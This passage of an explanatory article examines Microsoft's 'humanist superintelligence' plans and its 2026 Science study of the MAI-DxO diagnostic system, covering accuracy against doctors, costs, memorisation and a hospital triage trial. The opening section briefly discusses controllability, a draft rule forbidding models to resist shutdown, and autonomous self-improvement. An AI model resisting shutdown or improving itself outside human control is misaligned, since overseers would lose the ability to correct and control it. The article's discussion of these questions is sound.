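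### Does "humanist" solve anything?

Some people who worry about AI find "superintelligence" unacceptable even with "humanist" added. Albergotti notes that in October 2025, the month before Suleyman's essay, hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for an outright ban on superintelligence. The *Pro Human AI Declaration* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably.

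Suleyman agrees with much of the declaration. Its signatories want people to be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and his draft code forbids models to resist being shut down. They disagree about what to do until superintelligence can be guaranteed safe. Suleyman himself says nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, so the declaration's condition for building superintelligence has not been met. The declaration also rejects systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. Suleyman's pursuit of recursive self-improvement would break that rule unless people stayed in charge of each step.

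Microsoft's best defence is that diagnostic systems are not what these campaigners want to stop. This seems right, because letting a program suggest a blood test doesn't require knowing how to control a mind that outthinks all of humanity. The objection would barely apply to the program if Microsoft hadn't called it a step towards superintelligence. The defence is much weaker for the MAI Superintelligence Team as a whole, because Suleyman set it up to build frontier models, which will be general.

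It is also unclear whether Microsoft would keep to its limits under pressure. Albergotti thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, since he was talking about the dangers long before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and adds that control is good business because companies want software that behaves predictably. Hospitals presumably want the same. But Axios warned that Microsoft's approach could be more expensive or less efficient than that of rivals with fewer safeguards. If a rival's less restricted system diagnosed noticeably better, the commercial argument for restraint would weaken, and so would the medical one, because patients would be missing out on better diagnoses.

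Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". Outsiders would need a way to check that Microsoft was respecting those constraints. Suleyman has called for AI companies to disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties", though he told Herrera that the industry still had to find a neutral body for the job and agree on what it would do. Medicine is better placed than most fields because it already has journals, hospital ethics committees and drug regulators that examine developers' claims. A company that wanted to show that its superintelligence was humanist could start by giving them the evidence.

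## The 2026 Science paper, the hospital study and public access

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's diagnostic research as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Microsoft AI released a follow-up post, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the same day. The paper has fifteen authors, all from Microsoft, including King, Nori and Suleyman. Unlike the 2025 version, it has passed peer review.

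The test still uses a simulated patient who answers typed requests. The researchers ran it with newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In response to two complaints about the earlier version, they let a group of doctors look things up and added 325 emergency admissions to the journal's collection of difficult cases.

### Doctors with textbooks and the internet

MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the NEJM cases correctly. Doctors working from memory got 22.3%, close to the 2025 figure, while doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet got 36.1%. Critics were therefore right that the closed-book rule had held the doctors back. But access to reference material closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap, so most of MAI-DxO's lead must have another cause.

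The open-book score may even overstate the doctors' diagnostic skill, because the cases are online. The researchers banned web searches in 2025 for this reason. Unless they blocked the relevant pages this time, a doctor who searched for the right combination of symptoms could have found the published answer.

News reports disagreed about the size of the lead because they compared the system with different groups of doctors. Reuters called it "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, which is the open-book comparison (83.2 divided by 36.1 is 2.3). The Indian news site Ummid ran the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), which fits the closed-book ratio of 3.7. The open-book comparison is fairer because doctors at work can look things up.

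The doctors reportedly worked on only 56 of the 304 cases, while MAI-DxO's score covers all of them. The comparison would favor MAI-DxO if those 56 were unusually hard, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. MAI-DxO's score of 83.2% means about 253 correct answers. If it had done no better than the open-book doctors on the shared 56 cases, it would have got about 20 of them right and needed 233 of the other 248 (94%) to reach its total.

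Memorisation is harder to rule out than it was in 2025. Most of the 56 cases were too recent for the older models' training data, but newer models generally learn from newer text, so GPT-5.5 may have read some of these cases along with their answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues also say on *SDBench*, the project page for the test, that the published results combine the test cases with a validation set, which developers normally use to check a system while they are still adjusting it. Still, MAI-DxO did about as well on those 56 cases with o3 in 2025, so it evidently doesn't need to have seen the answers to score this well.

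### The emergency cases

The emergency cases come from MIMIC, a database of anonymised hospital records. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the doctors 46.8%. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that Microsoft described this as 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy on common emergency presentations. The lead is smaller than on the NEJM cases, but it matters more because far more patients have problems like these. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, since people must complete training and accept a data use agreement to read the records.

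However, 46.8% is a surprisingly low score for doctors on common problems, and the simulation probably accounts for some of this. A doctor at a keyboard can't see how ill someone looks, press on a painful abdomen or examine an X-ray. MAI-DxO can't do these things in the simulation either, but unlike a doctor, a language model normally works from text alone. The answer key may also be demanding, because hospital staff often settle on a final diagnosis only after days of tests and observation.

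The new cases only partly address the objection that everyone in the 2025 test was ill. Nori and colleagues describe the MIMIC cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. This suggests that most of the cases involve people ill enough to be admitted. Someone who arrived with chest pain, turned out to have indigestion and went home an hour later would probably not be included. Such patients are common in emergency departments, so the new cases provide little evidence about false alarms.

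### What the accuracy cost

According to IT之家, Microsoft said that MAI-DxO needed only a half or even a third of what the doctors spent. This cannot be true of the most accurate version, which reportedly spent $5,431 per case, compared with the doctors' $4,725. The claim fits only the versions that gave up a little accuracy and spent far less. The 2025 announcement had the same problem.

The doctors' average spending has also risen, from $2,963 per case in 2025, which makes the machine look less expensive by comparison even if its own spending has not changed. The budgeted version's $2,396 per case was a fifth less than the doctors' average in 2025 and would be about half their new average. The doctors may have spent more because reference books helped them think of more diseases to test for, or because the researchers changed how they priced the tests.

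Hospitals will probably be more interested in the cheaper versions. Nori told Reuters that the team was measuring "how judiciously and carefully" the system works through a case, as well as its accuracy. A system that is a few points less accurate but orders half as many scans might be a better choice on an ordinary ward, but a worse one for a patient whom several doctors have already failed to diagnose.

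### Stronger models and the panel of doctors

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) writes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement in the study came from stronger models, and that Microsoft's orchestrator added some more. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and again got its best results with OpenAI's, this time GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although Microsoft AI now lists a reasoning model of its own, MAI-Thinking-1.

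The newer models did not raise the headline score. With o3, MAI-DxO had already scored 81.9% with a single panel and 85.5% with several. The researchers revised the study between the two sets of results, so a difference of two or three points means little. But the scores seem to have levelled off in the low-to-mid 80s. Some of the cases still missed may have a published diagnosis that experts could dispute, or may depend on a detail that no reasonable doctor would ask about. If so, even a much better model would not get close to 100%, and the NEJM cases will become less useful for telling good systems apart.

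One case in the paper, retold in DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), shows what the orchestrator can add. The patient had been falling over for several months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. Plain GPT-5 focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of causes that did not include the right one. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass, which makes it harder to absorb nutrients, and seldom ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed the diagnosis.

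Any doctor could recognise scurvy from a textbook description, and GPT-5 certainly had the information to do so. It failed because it stuck with its first explanation. A nerve disease might account for the falls, but it would not make someone's gums bleed. The panel's Dr Challenger is meant to catch this kind of mistake. As in the 2025 hand-sanitiser case, the decisive clues came from the patient's history and habits, so they cost very little to obtain.

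The researchers picked this case to illustrate how the panel can help, so it doesn't show how often the panel does. But there is independent evidence of the weakness. According to a summary by M3 Global Research, a medical survey company, Rao and colleagues found in a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

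### What outside experts made of it

Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who runs a health-AI company, was unimpressed by the orchestrator. Yeşil (2026) argues in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that most of the system's performance comes from the language models, and that high accuracy on written cases does not make a system safe. Hospitals have missing data and unpredictable patients, and a correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the patient gets better.

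These are good points, and the last is especially important. A correct diagnosis of an untreatable disease may change nothing, while a vague but prompt "this looks like sepsis, start antibiotics" can save a life. But Yesil goes too far in calling such tools "sophisticated lookup engines". Looking something up only helps a doctor who already has some idea of what to look for. The open-book doctors had many sources to consult and still got nearly two-thirds of the cases wrong.

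The comparison also still lacked specialists and hospital teams, which was the most important gap on the human side of the study. No one in the test interpreted a scan, because findings came as text. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the software supplied a written description of thickened tissue, so a radiologist had already done the difficult work of identifying it.

In April 2026, Science had published another comparison of AI with doctors, in which Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model. According to the press release, the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but called that claim too optimistic. He pointed out that the emergency task was to list possible diagnoses as a second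 opinion, without making decisions in real time or managing patients.

Microsoft's test comes closer to an emergency doctor's work in one respect, because MAI-DxO had to decide which facts to collect, whereas someone giving a second opinion starts with facts that another doctor has collected. King made a similar point about multiple-choice exams when he told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But MAI-DxO begins each case with a short summary, and a doctor or a researcher decided what belonged in it. Carneiro's main objection also applies to Microsoft's test, because no patient's care depended on the answers in either study.

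### The study in the waiting room

MAI-DxO has so far worked only on historical cases, as the Czech journalist Homola (2026) notes in the headline *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* ("Microsoft's AI beat the doctors but has yet to see a real patient"). A study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, should change that. Reuters reported that the researchers would test how well the system triages patients in emergency department waiting rooms, sorting them by how urgently they need care. DoNews adds that patients will deal with the system directly. Yesil also mentions a trial at the Mayo Clinic, which Reuters does not.

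Triage is a sensible place to start because it exposes the system to the people missing from the benchmark. Some people in a waiting room are having heart attacks, while others have sprained ankles or are mainly worried. If the system treated every headache as a possible brain tumour, nurses would soon learn to ignore it. Missing an emergency would be worse, because a woman having a heart attack with unusual symptoms might die if the system told her she could wait.

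The patients will also be much less cooperative than the simulated one. SDBench's Gatekeeper answers each question clearly. A real patient may be in pain, forget to mention a medicine, speak little English or be too embarrassed to admit to drinking hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO's skill at choosing questions will help less if the answers are unreliable, which could lower its accuracy more than any flaw in its medical knowledge.

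Triage, however, does not require a diagnosis. A nurse can see that a grey, sweating man needs a doctor immediately without knowing why. If the study succeeds, it will be evidence that the system can sort patients safely, but only indirect evidence that it can diagnose rare diseases. The MIMIC records also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the system will be tested on patients similar to those it has already done well on. A small rural hospital with fewer scanners and different patients would be a harder test.

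Other researchers can check some of the work. Microsoft has released the code for SDBench, including the instructions for the Gatekeeper and the Judge. Outsiders must license the NEJM cases from the journal and get credentials for the MIMIC records. The code comes with five invented cases that anyone can use, but Nori and colleagues say these are for development and unsuitable for reporting how well a system diagnoses. The ready-made diagnostician on the project page is a baseline agent that runs on GPT-5 by default. A university with a licence could give specialists the cases in their own fields, which would fill the largest gap in Microsoft's comparison.

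### What the public can use

According to Сизов, King told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. MAI-DxO could help with this if it works on real patients, especially where there are few doctors. But better diagnosis also creates demand for treatment, which still needs staff.

For now, the public cannot get a diagnosis from the system that scored 83%, which Reuters described as technology that King's team is still developing. Microsoft's closest public offering is Copilot Health, which interprets medical records and wearable data. King says it doesn't give definitive diagnoses, whereas MAI-DxO had to commit to one in the experiments. The 83% score therefore doesn't measure Copilot Health's accuracy, even if the two share technology.

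Microsoft has attached the phrase "medical superintelligence" to both, which could easily mislead users. Someone with bleeding gums who read about the scurvy case might reasonably expect the app to diagnose them too. The app could perhaps suggest asking a doctor about vitamin C, but it could not take a blood sample, and MAI-DxO needed a blood test result to confirm its answer.

Suleyman still expects the larger goal within a few years, as he did in November 2025. He thinks AI could match doctors in that time, according to *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), from the Polish site Spider's Web. He seems to mean the whole of a doctor's work, since he made this prediction while announcing that AI had more than doubled doctors' scores. In December 2026 he told a Fortune conference that AI models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according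 to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). That forecast was about AI in general, and medicine will probably take longer. However good the models are by then, hospitals will have to recruit and follow up patients, and regulators will have to examine the results.
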